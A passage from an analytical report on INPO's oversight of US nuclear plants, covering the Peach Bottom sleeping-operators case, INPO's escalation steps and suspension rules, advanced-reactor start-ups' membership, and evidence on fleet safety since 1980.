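The NRC checks the accreditation process. Its observers accompany INPO teams to see whether they review training thoroughly, and watch the Board to judge its decisions, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task HF2*. In 2003, the observers' comments on the Board were positive overall. The NRC also looks for training problems in accident and inspection reports, and can inspect a programme itself if it has cause. In its 2026 report, the NRC said it had seen no notable increase since 2022 in trends associated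 with training deficiencies and operator errors.

The NRC has its own evidence about how well control room operators are trained, which is reassuring. Since 1999 it has let utilities write the licensing examinations, and most do. But NRC staff review the questions, give every operating test and decide who gets a licence. The NRC also regularly inspects each plant's retraining of licensed operators. If the Accrediting Board approved a bad operator programme, its candidates would probably start failing the examinations.

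The NRC has no comparable test for mechanics, electricians or chemistry technicians, who don't need a federal licence. If the Board renewed the accreditation of a poor maintenance training programme, the NRC might not find out until a badly repaired pump failed. The NRC's cuts to routine inspections make a late discovery somewhat more likely. Relying on INPO is therefore riskier for maintenance training than for operator training. The NRC could reduce the risk by inspecting a few accredited maintenance programmes each year without waiting for a problem.

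## What happened when Peach Bottom kept failing its reviews?

Outsiders seldom learn how INPO deals with a badly run plant. The exception is Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania that Philadelphia Electric operated. In a letter of 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described three years of dealings with the company and attached 17 sets of supporting papers, including evaluators' notes and correspondence with the chief executive. Austin, Philadelphia Electric's president, sent the whole package to the NRC, which kept it on file.

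Pate was a party to the dispute and wanted readers to blame the company's managers, but he included the company's replies. In his covering note, Austin said the letter raised no new substantive issues, and he accepted that the company had not responded adequately.

### Warnings to the chief executive

In December 1984, INPO's fourth evaluation of Peach Bottom found that the plant's performance was declining. At the exit meeting a few weeks later, INPO gave its reasons to Austin and to James Everett, the chairman and chief executive. Supervisors were unwilling to confront people who did poor work. Plant managers were reluctant to be strict because they thought their superiors might overrule them. Many of the problems had also appeared in earlier evaluations.

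INPO's team returned in December 1985, sooner than usual. Before the exit meeting, Pate sent Everett extracts from the team's notes and told him that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". Some lapses in the notes look minor, such as an operator handing over to the next shift in the locker room. More worryingly, one control room operator did not know that an important pump was running, and some operators out in the plant were reading unauthorised material.

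On 7 January 1986 INPO gave Peach Bottom a 5, its lowest rating. It also told the executives that their record raised "substantial questions" about whether the company was keeping its commitment to the industry. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit to Peach Bottom, and only three others were rated that low.

Everett's managers came to the meeting ready to argue. They successfully challenged four or five findings, and the discussion kept returning to those. Six days later, Pate wrote to Everett again. He said the team had recorded 431 individual shortcomings, and that even with a fifth of them removed, Peach Bottom would still have had far more than most plants. He accused the managers of using their knowledge to defend the status quo, and said performance would not improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change. Everett replied that Pate had misread the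 meeting, but he agreed that the plant needed significant improvement and promised not to rest until INPO rated it among the best.

In March 1986 Peach Bottom's operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO had warned the industry about such mistakes in December 1983. The plant's training coordinator later put an INPO report on the subject on the operators' required reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. In April Pate went to Philadelphia to discuss the incident privately with Everett and Austin.

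A small INPO team also visited that month to check progress. It found some improvement, but one evaluator noted that a shift technical adviser, whose job was to give the operators engineering advice, had kicked an operator behind the knee while the operator was running a reactor. On another occasion the adviser threw a notepad at an operator. Neither supervisor in charge reprimanded the adviser.

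INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986 and raised its grade from 5 to 4, though there was little evidence of improvement. It counted 23 open issues, down from 25 a year earlier and 26 in 1984, and attributed 20 events at the plant over the previous 22 months to inadequate guidance and supervision of the operators. Even so, INPO planned to wait 10 to 12 months before the next full evaluation, with a progress check after six. After giving the plant a 5, it had planned to return within nine months.

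### The sleeping operators

In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric, which had designed the reactors, and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. According to Pate, the engineers told company managers what they were seeing, and when that achieved nothing, they went to the NRC.

The NRC's regional office received a report of sleeping operators on 24 March 1987, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). A week later, on 31 March, the NRC ordered the company to shut down the reactor that was running and keep both shut. It said that every level of plant management either knew or should have known about the operators' behaviour, and had done too little or nothing about it.

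The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that at least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant had been asleep at the same time. In May the company told INPO that it had allegations against essentially all the control room operators. Some had also been playing video games.

### Philadelphia Electric blames the plant

Everett asked INPO for help in April 1987, and Pate formed a panel of four managers from other utilities and his assistant. The panel was supposed to learn what had happened and advise on the recovery plan. Pate expected this work to take each member about a week. But the company sent its plan to the NRC on 7 August without giving the panel a proper chance to review it.

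The company's directors had meanwhile set up a committee to oversee its nuclear operations. The committee hired Dennis Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been INPO's first president, as a consultant, so it was probably more willing than most to listen to INPO. It asked Pate for a briefing, and on 28 August he told the directors that the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last.

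Pate's main objection was that the plan blamed the operators instead of their managers. He had watched crews at every commercial plant of this general type in the country and thought they were much alike, so he concluded that if Peach Bottom's crews behaved badly, it had to be because of how the company managed them. The plan required operators to undergo psychological assessment, and Pate said they would reasonably ask why their managers did not have to.

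Austin met Pate on 10 September to rebut this, saying a consulting firm had found that the problems were unique to the plant. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems began at head office, and that he had made this clear to Everett and Austin weeks earlier.

The executives nevertheless repeated their explanation publicly to the NRC's commissioners on 14 September. In the transcript, *Briefing on the Status of Peach Bottom* (1987), Everett called the shutdown the most devastating event of his career with the company and said the most serious problem was a lack of leadership at the plant. Austin admitted that head office had been slow to see how bad things were, but called the deficiencies "site specific".

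Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman, told them that they had either known what was going on and condoned it or had not known, and that both were serious. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. Austin later told a member of Pate's panel that the reaction was about what he had expected.

The company changed its position only after the NRC rejected the plan. On 8 October the agency wrote that the company still had not explained why it failed to find and fix its own problems. The company announced a reorganisation the next day. In a revised plan in November, it said that corporate management had failed to recognise how serious the problems were becoming, which was much the same as what Pate had told the directors in August.

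INPO had evaluated the plant again in September, and on 29 October it gave Peach Bottom its second 5. INPO sometimes postpones grading a plant that has been shut for months, but this time the team thought it had seen enough to give a grade. The plant had more than 6,000 open maintenance requests. In the radioactive waste control room, 22 of the 23 drawings INPO checked were out of date. Early in the exit meeting, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

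### The letter of 11 January 1988

By December Pate suspected that the company had not told him everything. Austin at first refused to let INPO see the records of the company's internal investigation, but agreed after a long telephone call in which Pate insisted that INPO had a right to know the facts. On 10 December an INPO manager went through about seven inches of interview notes. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and another when only one person was there while the plant was running. The company had written no analysis of any of this.

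A month later Pate wrote to Robert Harrison, who chaired the directors' committee. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but most of the letter was about their superiors. The plant manager, the shift superintendents and others at Peach Bottom had lost their posts. As far as Pate could tell, nobody at head office had been held accountable, and he thought operators around the country would conclude that the company had scapegoated the crews.

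Pate made three recommendations:

- The company should analyse its investigation records properly and write a report with conclusions.
- It should cut back the inspectors, committees and advisers it was adding outside the normal chain of command, because they weakened the managers who were supposed to be in charge.
- It should change its corporate culture by bringing in enough outsiders and holding people accountable. Hiring one senior nuclear executive would not be enough.

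The second recommendation is the hardest to accept. Pate argued that the operators had probably behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers. He may have been right, but those engineers were outside the chain of command, and they exposed the problem.

He had just told the directors that top management was at fault and that putting the same managers in new positions would probably change little. This implied that Everett and Austin should go, though he never wrote that.

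Pate enclosed copies for all the directors. He also asked Everett to give or show the letter to three outside groups, each with its own leverage over the company.

| Recipient | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Electric's directors | Replace the chief executive and president |
| The utilities that owned shares in the plant | Press for new management at a plant they helped pay for but did not run |
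| NEIL, which already had a right to INPO's reports | Reconsider the plant's insurance |
| The NRC's chairman, its top staff official and its regional administrator | Keep the reactors shut |

Everett therefore had to distribute a long criticism of his own management or explain why he would not. The request also let INPO inform the NRC without breaking its promise of confidentiality, because the company would hand over the letter itself. Austin sent the letter to the NRC's regional administrator on 29 January. By then, he wrote, the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation, 12 of them as managers or supervisors.

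### Who left and what it cost

Austin resigned as president in February 1988. Everett gave up his posts soon afterwards, and Joseph Paquette succeeded him as chairman and chief executive. Two other senior executives responsible for the company's reactors had retired at the end of 1986, before the shutdown.

The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, two years after closing it. The commissioners voted 3 to 0, and a fourth abstained because he had been a director of a part-owner's parent company. The Los Angeles Times put Philadelphia Electric's costs at about $250 million, including modifications, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. Of the 39 control room operators at restart, 24 had been there before the shutdown. The company had retrained them all and replaced the high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

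The fine was about half of 1 percent of the total. The shutdown cost an average of more than $300,000 a day over the two years, which was more than the entire $200,000 fine the NRC had imposed on the company for operators' errors in 1986.

Peach Bottom did recover, and it was one of the Exelon plants with WANO's highest rating in 2021.

### Did INPO get the plant shut?

The oil spill commission treated Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's authority in the industry. *Changing Business as Usual* says that INPO's concerns "prompted the NRC to order a shutdown", and that INPO then criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

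The first part of that account is doubtful. Pate, who had good reason to claim credit for INPO, attributed the order to reports of sleeping operators, which he said came from the General Electric engineers. The commission also says INPO's inspectors had been reporting employees asleep on the job, but Pate's chronology lists no such finding before the shutdown. INPO's evaluators had seen unauthorised reading and horseplay, but Pate complained in 1988 that the situation had been worse than the company let INPO know.

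The NRC also had its own reasons to distrust Philadelphia Electric. The grounds it gave for its order included its own inspections, assessments and fines as well as the report of 24 March. In June 1985, one of its inspectors had seen an operator who appeared to be asleep. The operator denied it and said he had been trying to trick the inspector. The NRC had also fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984, so INPO may not have been the first to notice a problem.

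Both organisations were pressing the company throughout this period.

| Period | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 to June 1985 | Finds declining performance and weak accountability | Sees an operator apparently asleep |
| January to June 1986 | Gives a 5 and checks progress | Imposes the $200,000 fine and criticises management |
| October to November 1986 | Raises the grade to a 4 | Sends its chairman to meet Everett privately |
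| March 1987 | | Orders the plant shut |
| August to October 1987 | Briefs directors and gives a second 5 | Rejects the recovery plan |
| January 1988 | Writes to the directors | Continues to review the revised plan |

INPO may still have helped indirectly. NRC officials who knew about INPO's criticisms would have been more willing to believe the engineers, and its warnings made it harder for the company to claim it was surprised. But INPO's concerns seem unlikely to have prompted the order, which came less than five months after INPO had raised the plant's grade.

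The case also shows that a plant could keep running after a 5. Peach Bottom operated, apart from outages, for almost 15 months after its first one. In 1987, INPO defined a 5 as meaning that the margin of nuclear safety was "measurably reduced". INPO added in a note that it would ask a utility to shut a plant, or not to start it, if the margin was no longer adequate. Pate mentions no such request at Peach Bottom, so he presumably thought the plant's margin was still adequate.

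The NRC had not done very well at finding the sleepers either. Most plants with two reactors had two resident inspectors, but Peach Bottom had three by early 1988, according to NRC testimony released with a memo by the agency's regional lawyer. In the memo, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, Gutierrez (1987) recorded a claim that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector. The claim had passed through several people before it reached him, and it may not be true. But two sets of inspectors visited the plant for years, and neither discovered how common the sleeping was until shift workers spoke up.

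### What INPO achieved alone

Philadelphia Electric drew up an improvement programme in 1985 in response to both INPO and the NRC. It produced a second after meeting the NRC's top staff official in August 1986, and it changed some senior managers at the end of that year. INPO had correctly identified weak accountability and poor support from head office more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, but its findings did not change the way Everett ran the company.

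Peach Bottom is serious evidence against the idea that embarrassment alone will move a chief executive to act. Everett's plant received the worst grade available, which only three other plants had received in the previous year. He met privately with INPO's president and received several blunt letters. He promised to improve and seems to have meant it, but his managers kept telling him things were better than INPO said, and he apparently believed them.

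INPO probably had more influence than the NRC over the executives' removal. The NRC could keep the reactors shut, but it had no ordinary way to choose a utility's president. Pate gave the directors a dated account of each warning and told them that the managers responsible were still in charge. Austin resigned within weeks. A regulator might have made the same case, but the directors would have found it harder to dismiss from Pate because his panel of managers from other utilities agreed with him.

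The company also faced pressure from outside INPO. A trade newsletter reported in September 1987 that the company might have to change its top management to win the NRC's support for a restart. Some of its sources wondered whether Zech had been hinting at this when he rebuked Everett and Austin. The directors were also paying for an idle plant. They might well have replaced Everett and Austin without Pate's letter, though perhaps later.

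Most plausibly, the NRC's shutdown of the plant made further delay very expensive, and INPO showed the directors where to look for the cause. Without the shutdown, Pate could have sent the same letter, but the directors would have had much less reason to act on it.

### The escalation ladder

Pate's account shows the order in which INPO increased the pressure in this one case. INPO's formal procedure may differ.

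1. INPO tells the chief executive at the exit meeting about problems that are too subjective for the written report (January 1985).
2. It brings the next evaluation forward and sends him evidence in advance (December 1985 to January 1986).
3. It gives the plant the lowest grade and questions the company's commitment to the industry (January 1986).
4. It writes to him, meets him privately and sends a small team to check progress (January to May 1986).
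5. It evaluates the plant again, ahead of the normal schedule (October 1986).
6. It brings in managers from other utilities (April 1987).
7. It briefs a committee of the company's directors (August 1987).
8. It writes to all the directors and asks the company to share the letter with the plant's co-owners, its insurer and the NRC (January 1988).

INPO could also have asked the company to shut the plant, or suspended its membership.

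INPO dealt with Everett and his managers throughout the first five steps, which took 22 months. It went to the directors only after the NRC had closed the plant. Even then, Everett had asked for the panel and the directors' committee had asked for the briefing, so the letter of January 1988 was the first time INPO had bypassed the chief executive without being asked.

INPO might have achieved more by going to the utility's directors in early 1986. By October 1987 it was strongly urging chief executives to show their grades to their own boards, in keeping with the Sillin report of 1986. But this still left the decision to the chief executives, who had the most reason to hide a bad grade. INPO's later procedure deals with this weakness more directly by letting INPO's chief executive take a dispute to the member's board.

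### Later cases

No later case is documented in nearly as much detail, so it is hard to say how often INPO has escalated this far since. According to the oil spill commission, INPO gave no ratings of 5 between the late 1980s and 2011. INPO's 2007 report does not name the utilities that had to appear before its board.

Other plants besides Peach Bottom also reached the third step in the 1980s. The three other plants in the lowest category in January 1986 must have had difficult exit meetings too, but their names and what INPO did next remain private. An NRC list from July 1988, released with Gutierrez's memo, shows that Pilgrim, Browns Ferry and one reactor at Sequoyah were also shut and needed the NRC's permission to restart. The list doesn't show whether INPO had also written to their directors.

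Perhaps no similar letter has become public since because INPO's escalation steps work. After 1988 every chief executive knew that two of their peers had lost their jobs after ignoring INPO, and might have given in at the second or third step. Plants also improved, so INPO had fewer reasons to escalate. Or INPO may have sent similar letters that the companies kept private. Pate's letter became public only because he wanted the NRC to see it and the NRC's files were open to outsiders.

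## Could a utility be expelled, and what would it lose?

INPO never suspended Philadelphia Electric, even when INPO's president was writing to the company's directors about their top executives' failings. Suspension is the last step in INPO's procedure, and it would frighten a utility only if membership offers something valuable that the utility could not easily get elsewhere.

### The theory of clubs

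The economist James Buchanan studied this kind of arrangement in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). He was interested in goods that fall between private goods, such as a pair of shoes, and public goods, such as national defence, which protects everyone in a country whether or not they pay for it. The members of a swimming club, for example, share a pool, and a fence keeps out people who have not paid. The pool is a club good, a benefit that members share and can deny to everyone else.

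Each new member of the swimming club reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. Buchanan's rule is to keep admitting people until the saving no longer makes up for the crowding. If the pool costs C a year and N members share the cost equally, one more member saves each of the others C/N − C/(N+1). INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, so a 23rd would save each of the others an average of about $217,000 a year, less their share of the cost of inspecting the newcomer. Crowding is also less of a problem for INPO than for a pool, because although its experts can be in only one place at a time, its information improves as more plants contribute to it.

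The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied the theory to voluntary programmes in which companies promise to do more than the law requires. Each member pays for something that benefits everyone, such as cleaner air, and in return gets a reputation that only members can claim. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they looked at ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. They thought the strongest programmes combined outside audits, published results and penalties for members that fell short. ISO 14001 required only the audits, but they found that American plants certified under it cut their pollution more than other plants did.

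INPO is an odd club by this standard. Its audits are thorough, but it keeps the results secret and has apparently never used its heaviest penalty. Every nuclear utility is a member, so membership does little for an established utility's reputation. Utilities must get some more practical benefit from it.

### What members get

INPO's most valuable possession is probably its record of what has gone wrong at nuclear plants. Members must report events to a shared database. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, they send at least a preliminary account of the most urgent events within six business days and a full account of routine ones within 90 days. The American fleet gains about as much operating experience in one year as a single reactor would in 95 years. INPO also receives reports from foreign plants through WANO.

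Some problems are too rare for one utility to notice. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of main generator failures that interrupted production or prolonged an outage doubled across the industry. Emergency shutdowns caused by generator problems rose from about two a year to about five. Even the higher figure is roughly one shutdown per reactor every 20 years, so the owner of a single plant would have seen no trend. The trend was visible in the industry's pooled data, and in 2004 the industry began sending special teams to review plants' generators.

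Members also get a lot of help. INPO sends teams to work on particular problems, and the teams leave a written report suggesting improvements. In an average year, more than 4,000 people attend over 100 seminars, workshops and technical meetings at INPO. *New Nuclear*, an INPO web page for newer companies, also lists help with outages, starting up a new reactor, and communications.

The table shows which of these benefits INPO could take away.

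| Benefit | Could INPO withhold it? |
|---|---|
| Event reports and performance data | Yes, but the utility would keep what it already had |
| Evaluations and continuous monitoring | Yes |
| Assistance visits and visiting experts | Yes, though a consultant or a friendly utility might help |
| Staff loans to and from INPO | Yes |
| Courses and workshops | Yes, though others could teach some of the material |
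| Accreditation of training | Probably, but the utility could try to satisfy the NRC in another way |
| Access to WANO through INPO | Probably |
| The industry's reputation for safety | No |

INPO can most easily withhold services that its own staff deliver in person. Information is harder to keep from a former member, because engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and the NRC publishes the event reports that operators must file with it. A suspended utility would also still have years of INPO manuals. Its losses would probably grow slowly, from very little in the first month to a great deal after five years, and its chief executive may retire before suspension has much effect.

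It is less certain that a suspended utility would lose access to WANO. It would lose its usual route, because INPO represents the American utilities in WANO. But companies can change regional centres. Place told Gallier that several utilities had moved from WANO's Moscow centre to the Paris one because of the war in Ukraine. An American utility could try the same, although WANO would have good reason to refuse a company that INPO had just suspended.

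New benefits may give utilities more to lose by leaving. INPO is working with the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute on a large language model for the industry, which would draw on more than 40 years of INPO's data. Place said they hoped to offer it to every American operator. A utility outside INPO would presumably not get it, or would at least struggle to argue that it should.

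A utility that left would at least save its dues, which average about $5 million a year per member, and could keep the staff it now lends. But a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million by INPO's estimate, so the average member recovers its dues if INPO's help prevents one shutdown every two years. That seems plausible, since the average member owns four or five reactors.

### The rules on suspension

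INPO's published account of its procedure mentions suspension but not expulsion. However, NEIL's 2013 insurance policy for South Texas also included a provision for INPO cancelling a membership, so expulsion was evidently possible. INPO's board approves the policy on non-compliance, so a utility facing suspension would deal with many of the same executives who hear its grades at the annual conference.

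No operator had left INPO by 2011, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, and one that did would have risked losing its NEIL insurance. INPO has more recently said that every licence holder has remained a member without a break, which suggests that no operator has left since and that INPO has suspended none.

An unused penalty may be so frightening that nobody risks it, or nobody may seriously expect it. Even in the chemical industry, whose association can expel companies, informal pressure from other executives seems to have mattered more than the threat of expulsion.

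### An expelled plant goes on running

A utility expelled from INPO could keep operating its reactors, because its licence comes from the NRC and does not depend on INPO membership. INPO would lose the right to send evaluators, collect the plant's monthly data or demand a reply to its findings, but an accident at the plant would hurt the other members as much as before.

In the earlier illustration with 20 operators, one operator's $30 million safety programme saved it $20 million a year and saved the other 19 a total of $38 million. Suppose a defiant member has been running half the programme, with half the costs and benefits, and stops after the others expel it.

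| | Change each year after expulsion |
|---|---|
| Expelled operator's spending on the programme | Saves $15 million |
| Expelled operator's own expected losses | Rise by $10 million |
| The other 19 operators' expected losses | Rise by $19 million in total |

Before counting the lost benefits of membership, the expelled operator is $5 million a year better off, and the companies that punished it are $19 million worse off. The operator might not drop the programme, since it would still have to deal with the NRC. But the other chief executives would have to consider the possibility, and the operator would know this. Expelling an operator would also mean no longer watching its plant, which makes less sense the more dangerous the plant is.

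INPO's members have most to gain from including the companies they trust least. Members of a club usually want to keep out anyone who would spoil it for the rest, like the swimmers who share a pool in Buchanan's example.

The threat of expulsion still has some force because of how outsiders would react. INPO can keep a rating of 4 secret, but it could hardly hide a suspension, because NEIL would have to know and the NRC would soon notice. The NRC could send more inspectors. Lenders and directors would ask why every other nuclear utility in the country had stayed in. A company might well fear those questions more than losing access to a members' website. In that case, the penalty would depend mostly on the insurer and the regulator, and much less on the lost benefits of membership.

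Replacing the management is usually a better remedy than expulsion. It removes the people responsible while keeping the plant under INPO's oversight and entitled to its help, as happened at Philadelphia Electric. Expulsion punishes the whole company, including engineers who may have been trying to fix the problem, and could leave the same executives in charge with fewer critics. But INPO cannot dismiss anyone, so it has to persuade the utility's directors to do so.

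INPO now has ways to reach directors before a crisis. It runs a course with Emory University for new directors of nuclear utilities and, when invited, briefs boards on how their plants compare with the rest of the industry. Directors who already know INPO's people may take a warning more seriously, and are less likely to hear about the plant only from the chief executive. If they still decline to act, suspension might be a useful public signal that INPO has given up on the company's leadership, preferably with the NRC ready to step in.

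### The reactor start-ups

The established utilities all joined INPO within months of a frightening accident, so their membership is weak evidence of whether its benefits would attract anyone in calmer times. The new reactor companies are a better test. The Energy Department wanted its pilot programme for advanced reactors to have reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. In April, Camacho asked the nine participating companies whether they would join INPO's programmes.

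| Company | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | Already in the supplier programme |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Had not committed, but indicated that joining was possible |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

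The supplier programme is for companies that design or equip reactors, and it involves less than operators' full membership. Only one of the nine had accepted even this lighter arrangement.

Scott Morris, the former NRC official, thought that newcomers would question any expense that did not directly help them make money. They had not seen INPO make a plant more reliable, so they were more likely to see it as red tape. Aalo's adviser said that adapting INPO's methods to small reactors needed careful thought. Developers also worry about protecting their designs.

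INPO has tried to meet these objections. By April its supplier programme included 11 reactor vendors, from Westinghouse to much younger companies. INPO had also signed non-disclosure agreements with seven other companies and begun talking to five more. It was inviting newcomers onto a committee that advises it on changing its methods. INPO's *Member Services* describes its programmes as adaptable to any scale or technology. This claim is promotional, but INPO has some relevant experience. Through WANO's Atlanta centre, it helped a gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay in China move from construction to operation, and its staff visit the site several times a year.

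The figure of one company in nine probably makes the start-ups look more hostile than they are. Many would-be developers had only paper designs and were years from selling electricity, so they had no plant for INPO to evaluate. INPO was not ready for the pilot reactors either. The Energy Department authorises them, and INPO has little history of working on reactors at the department's sites. In January 2026, Place said INPO had not decided what support it would offer them. He expected more discussions when the reactors became commercial.

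TerraPower's decision to join INPO as it became more like a utility fits this explanation. The company was already in the supplier programme. It received a construction permit from the NRC in March 2026 and began building its Kemmerer plant in Wyoming in April, and INPO accepted it as an operating member in July. According to Nuclear News, it plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028 under Part 50, so it will have to meet the federal training rule. At 345 megawatts, Kemmerer is also well above the 100-megawatt threshold for sharing the cost of other companies' accidents.

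Joining also gave TerraPower a reputational benefit that no old utility could get. In the company's *CEO Statement* (2026), chief executive Chris Levesque presented membership as proof of its commitment to safety. This is the kind of reputation that Potoski and Prakash had in mind, and it is most valuable while competitors remain outside. As of December 2026, TerraPower still appears to be the only advanced-reactor company with full membership.

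### Why the same benefits don't attract everyone

An established utility that left INPO would immediately put its insurance at risk and complicate its training, at plants that are already earning money. A start-up without an operating reactor has none of this to lose. If it joined, it would spend money and staff time now, and perhaps disclose trade secrets, for help that it might not need until the 2030s, if it survives that long.

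The two groups would also get different things from the event database. Reports about large water-cooled reactors are useful to someone who runs one. Place argues that much of the experience carries over, because people make similar mistakes at any plant and the equipment outside the reactor is often similar. That is plausible, but it may not persuade a founder who is confident that the new design removes the old dangers, much as the utilities were confident before Three Mile Island.

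Newcomers can also get some of the benefits without joining INPO. Aalo's adviser said the company would keep using best practices from INPO and other sources, though it had not committed to joining. This is sensible for Aalo, and probably better for safety than ignoring INPO altogether. A start-up can also benefit from the public confidence in nuclear power that existing operators spent decades earning, without undergoing any INPO evaluations itself.

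The incentive to join INPO should grow as the companies approach commercial operation. Insurers look at INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Developers that run their own plants will need trained operators. Others may hire an existing utility that is already an INPO member to run their plants. Most companies that sell electricity will therefore probably join, but they may operate test reactors for some time first.

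INPO could try to bring the start-ups in earlier by setting easier standards for them. Potoski and Prakash recognised that easier standards attract more members but make membership worth less. If INPO relaxed its standards too much, the start-ups would be members but INPO could do little to make them safer, and the utilities might reasonably ask why their own plants still had to meet the harder standards.

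## Do these levers make plants safer?

INPO's standards are worth their cost only if they make accidents less likely. As evidence that they do, the industry usually cites how much better American reactors run now than they did around 1980. The improvement is very large, but INPO is only one of several possible causes.

### The record since 1980

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobby group, gathered four decades of INPO and NRC figures in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The table combines these figures with INPO's more recent account in the 2026 NRC report. The capability factor is the share of its maximum output that a plant can produce, leaving out losses its managers could not control.

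| Measure | 1980s | 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median capability factor | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% | Above 93% (2024) |
| Median automatic shutdowns per reactor | 7.3 (1980) | 0 | 0 (2018) |
| Unplanned shutdowns, whole fleet | 285 (1988) | 92 | 48 (2019) |

The average measurable radiation dose per worker also fell by a factor of eight over 40 years, and at the end of 2024 the fleet's total dose was still close to its record low.

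Progress has become harder lately. Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of significant events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering from its 2021 level, but concedes that this is proving difficult.

The NRC's ratings have improved too. About three quarters of reactors were in its top category when the present system began in 2000, compared with 90 of 95 for 2025. The other five were one step lower, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. But the NRC set many of the thresholds so that about 95 percent of plants would have met them in 1997 and 1998. A plant can therefore get a good rating today by performing about as well as plants did in the 1990s.

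Most of these figures measure reliability, while the public mainly worries about meltdowns. To estimate how reliability affects meltdown risk, NEI ran the NRC's computer models of six common plant types twice, first with equipment and shutdown data from around 1990 and then with current data. The estimated chance of core damage fell by a factor of 4.3 on average. For one common Westinghouse design, it fell from about 1 in 10,000 per year to 1 in 69,000.

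The operating record is too short to confirm numbers like these. American reactors have run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. If the risk were as high as 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of no meltdown in that time. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk much higher than that, but not enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 69,000.

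The models also assume that each plant complies fully with its licence and the rules. This is a serious limitation, because inspections are partly meant to find the plants that don't.

### What else changed after 1979

Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare with. The fleet's improvement could therefore be due mostly to INPO or mostly to something else that changed at the same time.

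The most obvious rival explanation is that the NRC tightened its rules for the whole fleet after the accident. There is some evidence that regulatory scrutiny helps. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences between plants. Review time is only a rough measure of scrutiny, but the result makes it difficult to attribute all of the improvement to INPO.

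John Taylor and Frank Wolak, two Stanford economists, admire INPO and think banks should consider something similar. Even so, Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, list several other causes:

- The utilities' research institute helped them standardise safety guidelines and inspection methods.
- The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, which spread the methods of the better operators.
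- Some states began rewarding utilities for high output. From 1988, for example, California let the owner of Diablo Canyon sell the plant's electricity at a fixed price well above its running costs.
- Wholesale electricity markets later gave many owners a similar reason to keep their reactors running.

Incentives and management can improve power stations that have nothing like INPO. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies, which found that forced outages at those plants fell by 25 percent.

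Wholesale markets cannot have been the main cause of the improvement in the United States, because utilities only began selling reactors to companies that compete in those markets in the late 1990s. By 2000, the median capability factor had already made more than nine tenths of its gain between 1980 and 2018, and about four fifths of the fall in unplanned shutdowns between 1988 and 2019 had occurred. Most of the improvement up to then must have come from INPO, the NRC, the state incentive schemes and growing experience.

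Experience probably mattered a good deal. A 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, summarised by Taylor and Wolak, modelled how long reactors ran before an unplanned outage. The risk of an outage fell as each plant gained experience, and it fell faster after Three Mile Island. The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. Both INPO's and the NRC's attention to weak plants should produce this pattern. Some of the worst plants may also have been unlucky before 1979 and would have improved anyway.

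Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998. According to Camacho, they found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when its purpose was safety. This is plausible, but every American plant belonged to INPO, so anyone modelling its effect has to assume how the plants would have performed without it. The result depends heavily on that assumption.

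### Plants that changed owners

Economists have had more success studying the sale of reactors, because utilities sold only about half the fleet and the rest can serve as a comparison. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, unsafe events fall from 10 a year to 6 at the sold reactors and from 9 to 7 at the others. Economists assume that events at the sold reactors would also have fallen by 2 without the sale, so they estimate that the sale caused the remaining fall of 2.

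Using this method, Hausman (2014) found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* that safety improved after the sales, contrary to a common fear that new owners would neglect it to make money. Her summary for a London School of Economics blog (Hausman, 2014) reported reductions in fires, unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, serious NRC enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. She warned that the estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare.

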